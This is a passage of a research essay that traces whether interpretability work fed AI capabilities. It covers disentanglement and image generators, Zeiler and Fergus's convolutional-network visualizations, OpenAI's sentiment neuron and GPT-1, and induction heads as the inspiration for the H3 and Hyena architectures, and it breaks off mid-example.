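Results conflict most on whether disentangled networks cope better with new combinations of familiar factors. The first tests were encouraging. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a model could reconstruct kinds of handwritten digit that had been removed from its training data, such as thick 7s and narrow 0s. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019), the training images left out a whole region of possible combinations, and a VAE with a new type of decoder represented images from that region almost perfectly. With a conventional decoder, the VAE's code was badly entangled. Because the two models differed in their decoders, the new decoder may have produced both the disentanglement and the generalization, without one causing the other.

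Later studies that compared many models were less favorable. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), separate groups led by Montero and Xu found no correlation, or even a negative one, between disentanglement in VAE-type models and performance on new combinations. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained a classifier without certain pairings of shape and size, then tested it on those pairings. Accuracy was often no better than guessing. The same representations gave good results on randomly sampled test images, so the low accuracy was due to the new pairings.

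One explanation is that a model can encode each factor in the same way whatever else is in the picture, and still fail when the factors affect one another. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) points to earlier work on such interactions, though it still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalization unclear. For example, a shadow's outline depends on both the shape of the object and the direction of the light. An encoder may encode both correctly, yet the decoder may be unable to draw the shadow for a pairing it hasn't seen.

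*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) calls the existing evidence mixed or limited, and examines what a vision model's representations must be like if the model generalizes from some combinations of factors to the rest. It concludes that the factors must correspond to directions at right angles to each other. This is compatible with the failures, because a model can meet this requirement and still lack something else it needs to generalize. Many standard disentanglement scores measure whether single units represent factors, but the directions need not coincide with single units, so a model could have the required structure and still score poorly.

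*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports the recent result most favorable to disentanglement. It trained one network on disentangled, symbol-like codes and another on entangled codes, then compared their AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After 4,400 training examples, the network with entangled codes reached 0.973 on an ordinary test and 0.917 on a test using a pair of categories missing from training. The network with symbolic codes did better on both, and its lead was larger on the missing pairs. But in the second test, the entangled network's AUC on its own training examples was also 0.917, so it seems to have had trouble learning the task, which is different from failing to generalize.

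In robotics, disentangling has become a design principle, but the evidence that it helps is indirect. *EmbodiedVAE* (2026) compresses video of robots into compact codes, using one branch for the moving arm and another for the surroundings. Training a model to predict the results of a robot's actions took less time and memory with these codes than with those of rival systems. The paper attributes this capability gain to the codes' compactness, and codes can be compact without being disentangled.

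*GDLAM* (2026) describes a network for robot pretraining that infers a code for the action connecting one video frame to the next and divides that code into four blocks. The network scores far above earlier models on three measures of disentanglement. But the evaluation treats each earlier model's code as a single block, which may put those models at a disadvantage on measures of separation. The measures also assess how a code is organized, and a better organized code doesn't necessarily make a robot better at picking things up.

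### What the image generators took

If disentanglement research led to better products, image generators are a good place to look, because a β-VAE is itself a simple image generator.

StyleGAN became well known for photorealistic faces of people who don't exist. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Karras, Laine and Aila say in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) that they borrowed the design from work on style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. In older GANs, random numbers enter the generator at its first layer. StyleGAN first passes them through a separate mapping network, whose output controls every layer of the generator.

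Karras and colleagues explain one advantage of the mapping network in terms of disentanglement. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, a code with a fixed distribution must be warped so that no random draw produces that combination, and the warping mixes hair length with sex. The mapping network's output has no fixed distribution, so it can undo the warping. Deeper mapping networks produced better images and better separated attributes. For faces, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 5.06 with no mapping network to 4.40 with eight layers (lower is better).

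The StyleGAN paper cites *β-VAE* twice, both times alongside several other works. One of these lists names disentanglement scores that Karras and colleagues decided not to use, because the scores need an encoder and a GAN has none. *β-VAE* is therefore a *background citation* for StyleGAN's architecture. The wider idea of a disentangled code mattered more, since it helped Karras and colleagues explain and evaluate their design, but they name style transfer as the design's source. They also report that the images continued to improve late in training while the code slowly became more entangled, so disentanglement and image quality did not always rise together.

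One of the replacement scores they invented, perceptual path length, has a firmer link to model design. It measures how abruptly an image changes when its code moves by a tiny step, on the theory that an entangled code produces sudden jumps. A year later, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, noticed that images with short path lengths looked better, with more coherent shapes. This finding led them to add a training penalty that pushes the generator towards equal changes in the image for equal steps in the code. The 2018 paper had suggested such a penalty.

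The penalty improved the FID on faces only slightly, from 4.38 to 4.34, and worsened it on cars, from 2.83 to 3.43. Architectural changes and larger networks then brought the figure for faces down to 2.84. The 2019 team argues that FID is too sensitive to texture and does not capture the improvement in shapes. They also found that the penalty made training more consistent and made it easier to work backwards from an image to its code, which helps to identify the network that produced a fake. Another group had already published a closely related penalty, so this work was hardly necessary for developing one.

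The first DALL-E, OpenAI's system for making pictures from captions, took the factor β in its VAE's objective directly from the β-VAE. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) used a VAE to compress each picture into a grid of 1,024 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. A transformer then learned to predict these tokens from the words of a caption. Ramesh and colleagues write that values of β above 1 are helpful in practice, citing Higgins and colleagues, and they settled on 6.6.

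Ramesh and colleagues wanted the β weight for a different reason, though. In a β-VAE, a higher β improves disentanglement but worsens reconstruction. In DALL-E, it made the network use more of its 8,192 token values and improved reconstruction, which they point out is the opposite of the usual trade-off. They took the adjustable weight from the β-VAE but had to find out by experiment what it did in their system, so the β-VAE counts as a *named inspiration*. The weight wasn't *necessary* for every system of this type either. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) used the same kind of VAE in a different model, found training more stable with β at 0.04 or below, and dropped the weighted term altogether.

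Later image generators mostly use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from images and then generates new ones from pure noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) made diffusion competitive by using a simplified training objective that gives more weight to the harder, noisier steps. This change cut the FID on a standard set of small images from 13.51 to 3.17. *β-VAE* is again a background citation, one of two works the paper cites as precedents for this kind of reweighting. According to *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), the explanation for the improvement came from a connection to score matching, a separate line of research.

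Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation that diffusion models need by running them on compressed codes instead of pixels. Stable Diffusion grew out of this work. One version of their autoencoder has the same KL term as a VAE, with a weight of about one millionth. At that weight, the term does little more than stop the codes from spreading out too far, which is the purpose they give for it. They credit the two papers that introduced the VAE, but they don't cite *β-VAE* or acknowledge any debt to disentanglement research.

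The original VAE contributed much more, both here and in DALL-E. But it was meant to model and generate data, so these gains aren't by-products of interpretability research. Research on making codes more readable contributed a training penalty to one generator and an adjustable weight to another.

### Causal models and sparse autoencoders

The impossibility result gave researchers a reason to stop relying on unlabeled, static images. Locatello and colleagues recommended moving to settings with some extra information, such as a few labels, the order of frames in a video, or the chance to interact with objects. They also suggested causal inference, the study of how a system responds when someone intervenes in it, as a possible framework.

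Causal representation learning follows this suggestion. It aims to find hidden variables that correspond to causes, so that a model can predict what happens when one of them changes. In the disc example, a learner that could turn up the brightness and observe the result would have evidence for preferring s and b to their mixtures. Bernhard Schölkopf, who co-wrote the 2019 study, was the lead author of a 2021 paper that *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* cites on using disentanglement to isolate causal variables. The shared author and the explicit recommendation support at least a *named inspiration*. Ideas also moved in the other direction. The 2019 paper says that its theorem agrees with an argument already known from research on causality, so the newer field could probably have reached the same conclusion without it.

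The connection to sparse autoencoders is looser. A sparse autoencoder represents a trained model's activations using a few features from a large set, and safety researchers use it to look for concepts inside language models. Like the β-VAE, it is trained to balance reconstruction against a penalty and is meant to produce features that each represent one thing. But the β-VAE compresses an image into a handful of units, while a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the model has units. Sparse autoencoders descend more directly from sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to explain cells in the visual system.

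Locatello's theorem helps explain why a sparse autoencoder needs an assumption to distinguish a model's true features from scrambled alternatives. The assumption is that only a few features are active at a time. If features are rare, a mixture of two of them is active more often than either one, so the description with the fewest active features tends to be the unmixed one. Where the assumption fails, there is no good reason to expect the method to favor the true features. Disentanglement and finding a model's features are logically similar problems, but that alone is not evidence that the designers of sparse autoencoders took the idea from disentanglement research.

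## Two early cases: ImageNet visualisation and the sentiment neuron

Researchers working on disentanglement tried to build readable representations into a network from the start, while others trained a network in the usual way and examined it afterwards. A stronger model followed in two early cases of this second approach, a 2013 study of image classifiers and OpenAI's 2017 discovery of a single unit that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative.

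The 2013 study examined AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Five copies of the network, working together, had a top-5 error of 16.4%, meaning that the right class was not among the five best guesses for 16.4% of the pictures. The best entry without such a network had an error of 26.2%.

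In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that nobody had a clear idea why these networks did so well or how to improve them, and they set out to address both problems. They argued that without such understanding, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error".

### From an activation back to the pixels

AlexNet is a convolutional network, whose first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, so a filter whose weights go from negative to positive responds strongly to edges where the picture goes from dark to light. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. A filter's responses across the whole picture form a feature map. The network sets negative responses to zero and, after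 some layers, keeps only the largest response in each small neighborhood, a step called max pooling. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps.

Anyone can print the weights of a first-layer filter as a small picture and see what it responds to. Filters in higher layers combine feature maps instead of pixels, so their weights mean little to the eye. To inspect them, Zeiler and Fergus attached a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs each layer's operations backwards. They showed AlexNet a picture, chose one strong activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and repeated three steps until they were back at the pixels:

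1. Unpool. Max pooling discards the position of the largest response, so they recorded it on the way up. On the way down they put the value back in that position.
2. Rectify. They set negative values to zero, because the feature maps on the way up had no negative values either.
3. Filter. They applied the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the part of the layer below that had produced it.

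The result is an image of the structures in the picture that caused the activation. Zeiler and Fergus did this with the nine strongest activations for each feature map. For one fifth-layer map, the nine original patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. Second-layer maps responded to corners and edges, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer maps to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects.

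Zeiler and others had introduced deconvnets two years earlier as a way for networks to learn from unlabeled pictures. Like attention, this interpretability tool began as a method for building models.

### Two faults in the first layers

The pictures revealed two problems in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but hardly to anything in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artifacts, false patterns that appear when something is sampled too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the artifacts to the first layer's stride of 4.

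For example, suppose a picture contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, and a filter responds most strongly at the center of each stripe. With a stride of 4, the filter lands at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. It is in the same place relative to a stripe only at 0 and 20, so the stripes appear to repeat every 20 pixels in the output passed to the next layer. With a stride of 2, the filter samples each stripe at least twice, and the responses preserve the true spacing.

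Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing disappeared. The error fell too:

| Network | Top-5 error, one network (validation) | Top-5 error, several networks (test) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18.2% (18.1% when Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it) | 16.4% (five networks) |
| Zeiler and Fergus's network | 16.5% | 15.3% (five networks) |
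| Wider middle layers added | 16.0% | 14.8% (six networks, one of them wider) |

Krizhevsky's team had itself reached 15.3%, but it used seven networks and extra training pictures from 2011.

### How much of the gain came from looking

With five networks in each case, the error fell by 1.1 percentage points. Adding a sixth network with wider middle layers lowered it further, to 14.8%, but Zeiler and Fergus found those widths by trying different sizes, so this second gain did not come from the visualizations.

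Zeiler and Fergus never tested their changes one at a time, so the share of the 1.1 points due to the smaller filters and stride is unknown. Their network differed from AlexNet in two other ways. AlexNet was split across two graphics processors and lacked some connections between the halves, which Zeiler and Fergus restored. Zeiler and Fergus also capped the size of the filters' weights after noticing during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest. They called this cap crucial, and it too came from inspecting filters.

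Extra computation may also have contributed to the gain. Halving the stride in both directions gives each filter about four times as many positions. A 7×7 filter has 49 weights per color, compared with 121 for an 11×11 one, so the first layer does roughly 1.6 times as many multiplications. Any change that added that much computation to the first layer might have produced some of the gain.

The deconvnet was needed only to reveal the aliasing in the second layer. Researchers already routinely printed first-layer weights, so they could see the gap in the first-layer filters without it.

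Visualization probably saved a good deal of computing, though, even if a search would eventually have found the same settings. Training one network took about 12 days on a single graphics processor, so trying four filter sizes with four strides each would have taken about 192 days on the same machine. Zeiler and Fergus could instead look at a trained network and see which settings to change.

### Deeper networks arrive

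Zeiler and Fergus added a footnote saying that entrants in the 2013 contest had already beaten their record. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, of the University of Oxford, entered networks now known as VGG and had an error of 7.3%. These networks have up to 19 layers of weights, while AlexNet and Zeiler and Fergus's network both have eight. The drop in error from 14.8% to 7.3% is several times larger than anything the changes to the first layer could have produced.

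In the 2013 paper, Zeiler and Fergus also deleted layers from their copy of AlexNet and retrained it. Removing two of the middle layers raised the error from 18.1% to 22.1%, and removing two of the last layers raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%. They concluded that overall depth was important, which the visualizations could not have shown.

VGG uses 3×3 filters with a stride of 1 throughout, rather than the 7×7 filters and stride of 2 that Zeiler and Fergus chose for their first layer. Simonyan and Zisserman cited the 2013 work as an example of how smaller filters and a smaller stride in the first layer had improved results, but their own paper was about depth. ResNet, the much deeper network that won in 2015, starts with 7×7 filters and a stride of 2. Its designers may have inherited these settings or chosen them independently.

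Simonyan and Zisserman had also worked on visualization, with Vedaldi. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a class. They computed the derivative ∂S/∂I by back-propagation, where S is the score for a class such as "dog" and I is the picture. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels, so one backward pass produces a whole map. They also showed that a deconvnet performs the same calculation except in how it handles the step that sets negative values to zero.

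The saliency paper shows no sign that this work helped them design VGG a year later. Their network was similar to AlexNet but narrower, and they drew no lessons from the maps about how to change it. It was already slightly more accurate than AlexNet, with an error of 17.7%, before they visualized anything. For future work, they planned to use saliency maps in training and did not mention making the network deeper.

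They did use the maps directly in the 2013 contest's other task, drawing a box around the object. Their method was trained without boxes and had an error of 46.4%. That was better than the 50.0% of their 2012 entry, which was trained with boxes, but far behind the winner's 29.9%. The 2012 entry had no convolutional network, so much of the improvement may be due to the network rather than the maps.

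Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations *determined a design choice*. They described the faults they saw, the settings they changed in response, and the error before and after, a much more complete record than most citation trails provide. But the finding was not *necessary* for progress in image recognition, since the large gains came from depth. The improvement was also not a capability externality, because better models were one of their two stated aims.

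### A unit that tracked sentiment

The features of these image networks were useful beyond ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus kept seven trained layers fixed and retrained only the final classifier on another collection of photographs. With six pictures per class, they beat a method that used sixty. Language researchers wanted a network that would similarly learn general features from plain text, so that a new task would need only a few labeled examples. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) mentions the success of reused image features in its introduction, and cites Zeiler and Fergus for the observation that the features in image classifiers progress from edges to textures to objects. This is a *background citation* because nothing in the paper's method depends on it.

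Radford and his co-authors at OpenAI wanted to know why features learned from plain text had so far done worse than networks trained directly on labeled examples. They suspected that the networks learning from plain text were too small, and that the novels they were trained on differed too much from the consumer reviews often used in the tests. So they trained a larger network on text that resembled the test.

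The sentiment neuron was found in a recurrent network, which carries information forward as it processes text. The network was a variant of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that helps recurrent networks keep information over many steps. It had 4,096 units and was trained only to predict the next byte, usually a single character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favorable. One pass through the 38 billion bytes took about a month on four graphics processors.

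To test what it had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over a sentence and took the final values z of the 4,096 units. They then trained a simple classifier to decide from these values whether the sentence was positive (y = 1) or negative (y = −1). Leaving out a constant, the classifier chooses one weight wᵢ for each unit so as to minimize

Σ ln(1 + e^(−y w·z)) + λ Σ|wᵢ|

The first sum runs over the labeled examples and is small when the weighted total w·z has the right sign. The second is an L1 penalty on the weights, with strength λ. The more common L2 penalty uses wᵢ² instead of |wᵢ|. A weight of 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty under L1 and 0.0001λ under L2. L2 therefore allows thousands of tiny weights, while L1 tends to set a weight to exactly zero unless its unit clearly helps.

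The team chose L1 because it worked better with very few labels, not because they were looking for an interpretable unit. According to OpenAI's post announcing the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they then noticed that the classifier was using surprisingly few units. Among these, they found a single unit that followed sentiment. Its value rose at words like "best" and fell at words like "horrendous", and its values for positive and negative reviews formed two clearly separated groups.

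### What the network could do with few labels

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. The classifier matched that combination with 232 labeled sentences and an older convolutional network with 11, though both had been trained on 6,920. OpenAI reported that it needed 30 to 100 times fewer labels. The 11-sentence result used over 600 times fewer, although this leaves out the month of training on unlabeled reviews.

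The neuron helps to explain why so few examples were needed. On a separate set of film reviews from IMDB, the team ignored all the other units and called a review positive if this one unit exceeded a threshold. This gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. If one unit holds nearly all the network's information about sentiment, a classifier needs few examples to find it. Advocates of disentangling had hoped for this advantage, and here it appeared in a network that nobody had trained to disentangle anything.

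The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the team fixed its value at 1, the reviews were favorable, and at −1 they were mostly unfavorable, with some praise. This was direct evidence that the network used the unit, and that the unit did not merely correlate with sentiment.

The network did less well on text unlike the kind it had seen. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of local businesses, its accuracy was 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that counted short sequences of words. Its accuracy had nearly leveled off after about ten labeled examples. It did poorly on a test of whether two sentences, mostly descriptions of pictures, had related meanings.

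Radford and colleagues could not say why sentiment had ended up in one unit. They suggested that sentiment is very useful for predicting the rest of a review, and that an LSTM's separate updates to each unit may favor features that line up with single units. They also described the neuron as a larger example of something already known, since Karpathy and others had found units in 2015 that tracked quotation marks and position in a line.

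### From Amazon reviews to GPT-1

In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it for each task by continuing its training on a small set of labeled examples. The model beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve tasks, including school reading tests and choosing the right ending for a story.

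Radford and Sutskever worked on both the sentiment neuron and GPT-1, and each project began by training a network to predict text. The 2017 sentiment neuron team then extracted features from the trained network without changing it, while the GPT-1 team fine-tuned the whole network. GPT-1 has no special unit for any concept, and its designers did not look for one.

In 2017 Radford and colleagues called it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to capture the exact sentiment of a review. GPT-1 nevertheless learned from such a collection, because books contain long stretches of connected text. After fine-tuning, it scored 91.3% on the Stanford sentences, almost as high as the Amazon model. Fine-tuning presumably made up for much of the mismatch between books and reviews.

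Pre-training improved the 2018 system's scores more than the transformer did. The full system averaged 74.7 across eight tests. The average fell to 69.1 when the team replaced the transformer with an LSTM, and to 59.9 when they kept the transformer but removed pre-training. If the sentiment neuron led OpenAI to pre-train on next-token prediction, it contributed to the more important of the two choices.

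It is harder to establish whether the sentiment neuron influenced GPT-1. The GPT-1 paper does not cite the sentiment neuron paper among its 71 references, so a citation graph would show no direct link between them. The nearest reference is a 2017 report by Radford, Scott Gray and Durk Kingma on software for networks with few connections. It is cited only in a table of results, as the source of a sparse version of the same type of byte-reading LSTM, which had scored 93.2% on the Stanford sentences. The GPT-1 paper describes work by two other groups as the closest to its own: Dai and Le, who pre-trained language models and fine-tuned them in 2015, and Howard and Ruder, who improved the method in 2018.

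Yet OpenAI acknowledged the link in its 2018 announcement of GPT-1, writing that it had developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work". This is better evidence than anything people said after GPT became famous.

### Did the neuron matter, or the accuracy?

In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever called the sentiment neuron work "the precursor to GPT-1" and said that "it influenced our thinking a lot". He recalled that the hard part had been realizing that predicting the next token was a worthwhile goal.

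This could mean that seeing an interpretable feature changed OpenAI's research direction. If so, interpretability contributed to one of the most important capability gains in AI. Alternatively, the team may have changed direction because the features transferred well to a labeled task, and the neuron was a memorable illustration.

Some of Sutskever's remarks emphasize the neuron itself. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that an LSTM with 500 cells had no sentiment unit, but one with 4,000 did. He took this as clear evidence that larger networks begin to capture meaning once they have little left to learn about spelling and grammar. Making this argument requires looking inside the network. The 2017 paper doesn't include this comparison. It mentions smaller candidate models, but only compares how well they predicted text, in order to choose a design.

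Sutskever told Huang that the neuron had "validated" an idea he already held when OpenAI began, that a system which compresses data well enough must discover what lies behind it. Prediction is closely related to compression because a character that a model gives a high probability takes fewer bits to store. The Amazon model needed 1.12 bits per byte on average, so in principle it could be used to compress the reviews to about a seventh of their size. On this account, the direction of the research came from Sutskever's existing conviction, which the neuron strengthened.

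The documents from the time put more weight on transfer. The team set out to measure the quality of learned features and found the neuron while training a sentiment classifier. The GPT-1 announcement describes the earlier finding as "surprisingly discriminative features", meaning features that are good at telling classes apart, and doesn't mention whether people can interpret them. Radford's view at the time appears in the 2017 paper, on which he is the first author. It ends by calling for more research on language modeling, on the grounds that ordinary next-step prediction is enough to learn high-quality representations. That conclusion doesn't depend on sentiment being concentrated in a single neuron.

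In a later Stanford CS25 talk, *Transformers in Language*, an OpenAI researcher traced the same development. He described the review experiment as the "first sign of life" for learning from unlabeled text, and GPT-1 as one of the first demonstrations that the approach worked broadly. He also said that GPT-1 was trained on the internet, when it was trained on books, so his account is not reliable on every detail.

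The two explanations overlap because the neuron was impressive partly for its accuracy, and classifying 92.3% of reviews correctly is itself a transfer result. Transfer explains the written record better, but the neuron seems to have made the result vivid enough for Sutskever to keep returning to it years later. Messages or meeting notes from the months between the two projects might show how much this mattered.

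According to OpenAI, the 2017 project as a whole was a *named inspiration* for GPT-1. The evidence that the neuron itself inspired GPT-1 comes mainly from Sutskever's recollections, and no feature of GPT-1's design can be traced to the neuron. Neither the project nor the neuron was *necessary* for GPT-1, since Dai and Le had used language-model pre-training two years before the neuron was found, and Howard and Ruder developed the method further at about the same time as OpenAI. The project was capabilities research from the outset. The researchers wanted better features for classifying text, and they found the interpretable unit because they had chosen a penalty that improved accuracy when labels were scarce.

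## Induction heads and the search for cheaper alternatives to attention

Radford's team found the sentiment neuron in a recurrent network, but after GPT-1 the leading language models were transformers, so interpretability researchers had to explain what attention heads do. The best-known result of that work is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic studied in the hope of making models safer. Within a year, other researchers were citing it in work on replacing attention with methods that need less compute.

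### A head that completes repeated patterns

Suppose a transformer has read these seven tokens:

Dr · Okafor · examined · the · patient · before · Dr

When a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later repeats "Dr", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, which copies into each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries the information that it followed "Dr". When the model reaches the second "Dr", the induction head uses this record to attend to "Okafor" and raise its probability. The two heads follow a general rule, so they would do the same for a pair of nonsense words that never appeared in training. Models with a single layer can't form induction heads because the two heads have to be in different layers.

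Anthropic's researchers first worked this out in very small models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and they measured it by comparing prediction errors at the 500th token with errors at the 50th. They also suggested that some induction heads match text that is similar but not identical. Such a head could help translate a sentence by finding the corresponding word in the other language and copying what came after it.

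Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In-context learning improved abruptly early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. They also switched off more than 50,000 individual attention heads to see what each contributed. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and they accept that something else could explain the correlation.

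The stated purpose of the research was to reverse-engineer models so that people could address safety problems more systematically. If this finding led to a better architecture, that would therefore be a capability externality.

### Two toy tasks and a layer built to pass them

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A transformer that is generating text also has to keep a record of every earlier token in memory. A state space model instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, called the state. It updates the state x with each new input u, and computes its output y from the state and the input:

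xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ
yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D in a state space model. Generating each new token takes the same amount of computation, however long the text is. By 2022 these models did well on audio and time series, but on language they often trailed transformers by several points of perplexity.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two toy tasks to find out what state space models lacked. In the induction task, a special marker appears once in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Fu and colleagues chose these tasks because Olsson's team had argued that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most in-context learning.

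Two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on the induction task, where guessing would score 5%, but better on associative recall, where guessing would score 25%. The new layer, H3, passed both. The table also gives perplexities on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters.

| Model | Induction | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
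|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

From the failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens in different places. H3 supplies both in five steps:

1. Multiply the input by three learned matrices to get three signals, a query Q, a key K and a value V, as attention does.
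2. Pass K through a state space model whose matrix A only shifts its contents along, so that each position can receive the key of the token before it.
3. Multiply the shifted key by V. A value gets through only if the right key came just before it.
4. Pass the result through a second state space model, with a diagonal A, which can hold what it receives for the rest of the text.
5. Multiply by Q, so that the stored value comes out only when the current token matches the key.

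The layer computes Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V), where ⊙ multiplies two signals element by element. Several copies run in parallel, and a final matrix combines their results.

The copy that handles the key "a" in the string above stores 2 when the layer reads it, because the shifted key shows that the previous token was "a". It stores nothing at "4", because the previous token was "c". When "a" returns at the end, the query lets the copy output the 2.

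The shift in the second step does the same job as the earlier head in Anthropic's circuit. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how two attention layers can solve associative recall, credit Olsson's team for the construction, and note that the first layer approximates a shift. They also write that research on the mechanisms of transformers "informed the design of H3" and their choice of tasks. The finding therefore *determined a design choice*. Other work shaped the layer too, including linear attention, an approximation of attention that uses less computation and is the source of the layer's multiplications.

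H3 on its own came within 0.4 points of the transformer and beat the older state space models by at least 3. With two attention layers, it beat the transformer by one point. But GSS, which had scored barely above chance on induction, came within 0.2 points of this version of H3 when it also had two attention layers. The layer inspired by induction heads therefore added very little in the version that beat the transformer. A likely reason is that two attention layers are enough to form an induction head, so the other ten layers no longer have to be good at recall.

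The toy scores were also only a rough guide to performance on real text. S4D did better than GSS on both toy tasks but worse on OpenWebText. The induction task is also easier than what an induction head does, because the model only has to detect one marker, while the head can search for any token.

The team scaled up the mixed version to 2.7 billion parameters. At that size, its perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text, was 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. That comparison did not include a GSS hybrid. A 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. That speed comes from the fixed-size state, which state space models had before anyone described induction heads.

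H3 set off a discussion among AI safety researchers in 2023 because the worry that interpretability might speed up capabilities had until then seemed mostly theoretical. One of them, Lawrence Chan, argued that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. People had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as Chan knew none of those advances had reached the best models, and structure that designers add to networks by hand rarely keeps its advantage as networks grow. The small difference between the two hybrids supports Chan's caution.

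### Hyena and a test that was too easy

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, 2023) generalized H3 two months after it appeared. Hyena alternates between multiplying by signals computed from the input and applying a convolution, the sliding filter used in image networks, but with a filter as long as the text. Storing a separate weight for every position would take too many parameters, so a small network computes the weights from the positions. H3 corresponds to a Hyena with two rounds of multiplication and convolution.

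Poli and colleagues describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and name recall and induction among them. They also cite work by Olsson's team as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which gave them a reason to look for a replacement. They made associative recall harder by using longer strings and more symbols, compared ways of producing the filters on it, and adopted the one that did best. Here too, the research on induction heads determined a design choice, although some of its influence came through H3.

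With strings of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right answer 97.2% of the time, and no other model that fitted in memory got above 2.3%. On ordinary text the gain was smaller. At 355 million parameters, Hyena used about 18% less computation than a GPT-style transformer and reached a perplexity of 9.2, against the transformer's 9.1. In a comparison of smaller models, it saved less than 1% of the computation.

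In late 2023, some of the same researchers found that the recall test had misled them. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that the best designs built from convolutions and multiplications were still up to 2.1 points of perplexity behind attention. They then isolated the tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier passage. For example, if "Tim Rice" appears twice in an article and the pair was rare in the training data, the second "Rice" is such a token. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

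The toy version had asked one question per string, always at the end, and used few different symbols. Real text calls for recall many times, over varying distances and with a large vocabulary. Hyena's filters weight earlier tokens by how far back they are, and the weights stay the same whatever the text says. If one name appeared nine tokens ago and another ten, no single setting of the filter suits both. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test with several questions per string:

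A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

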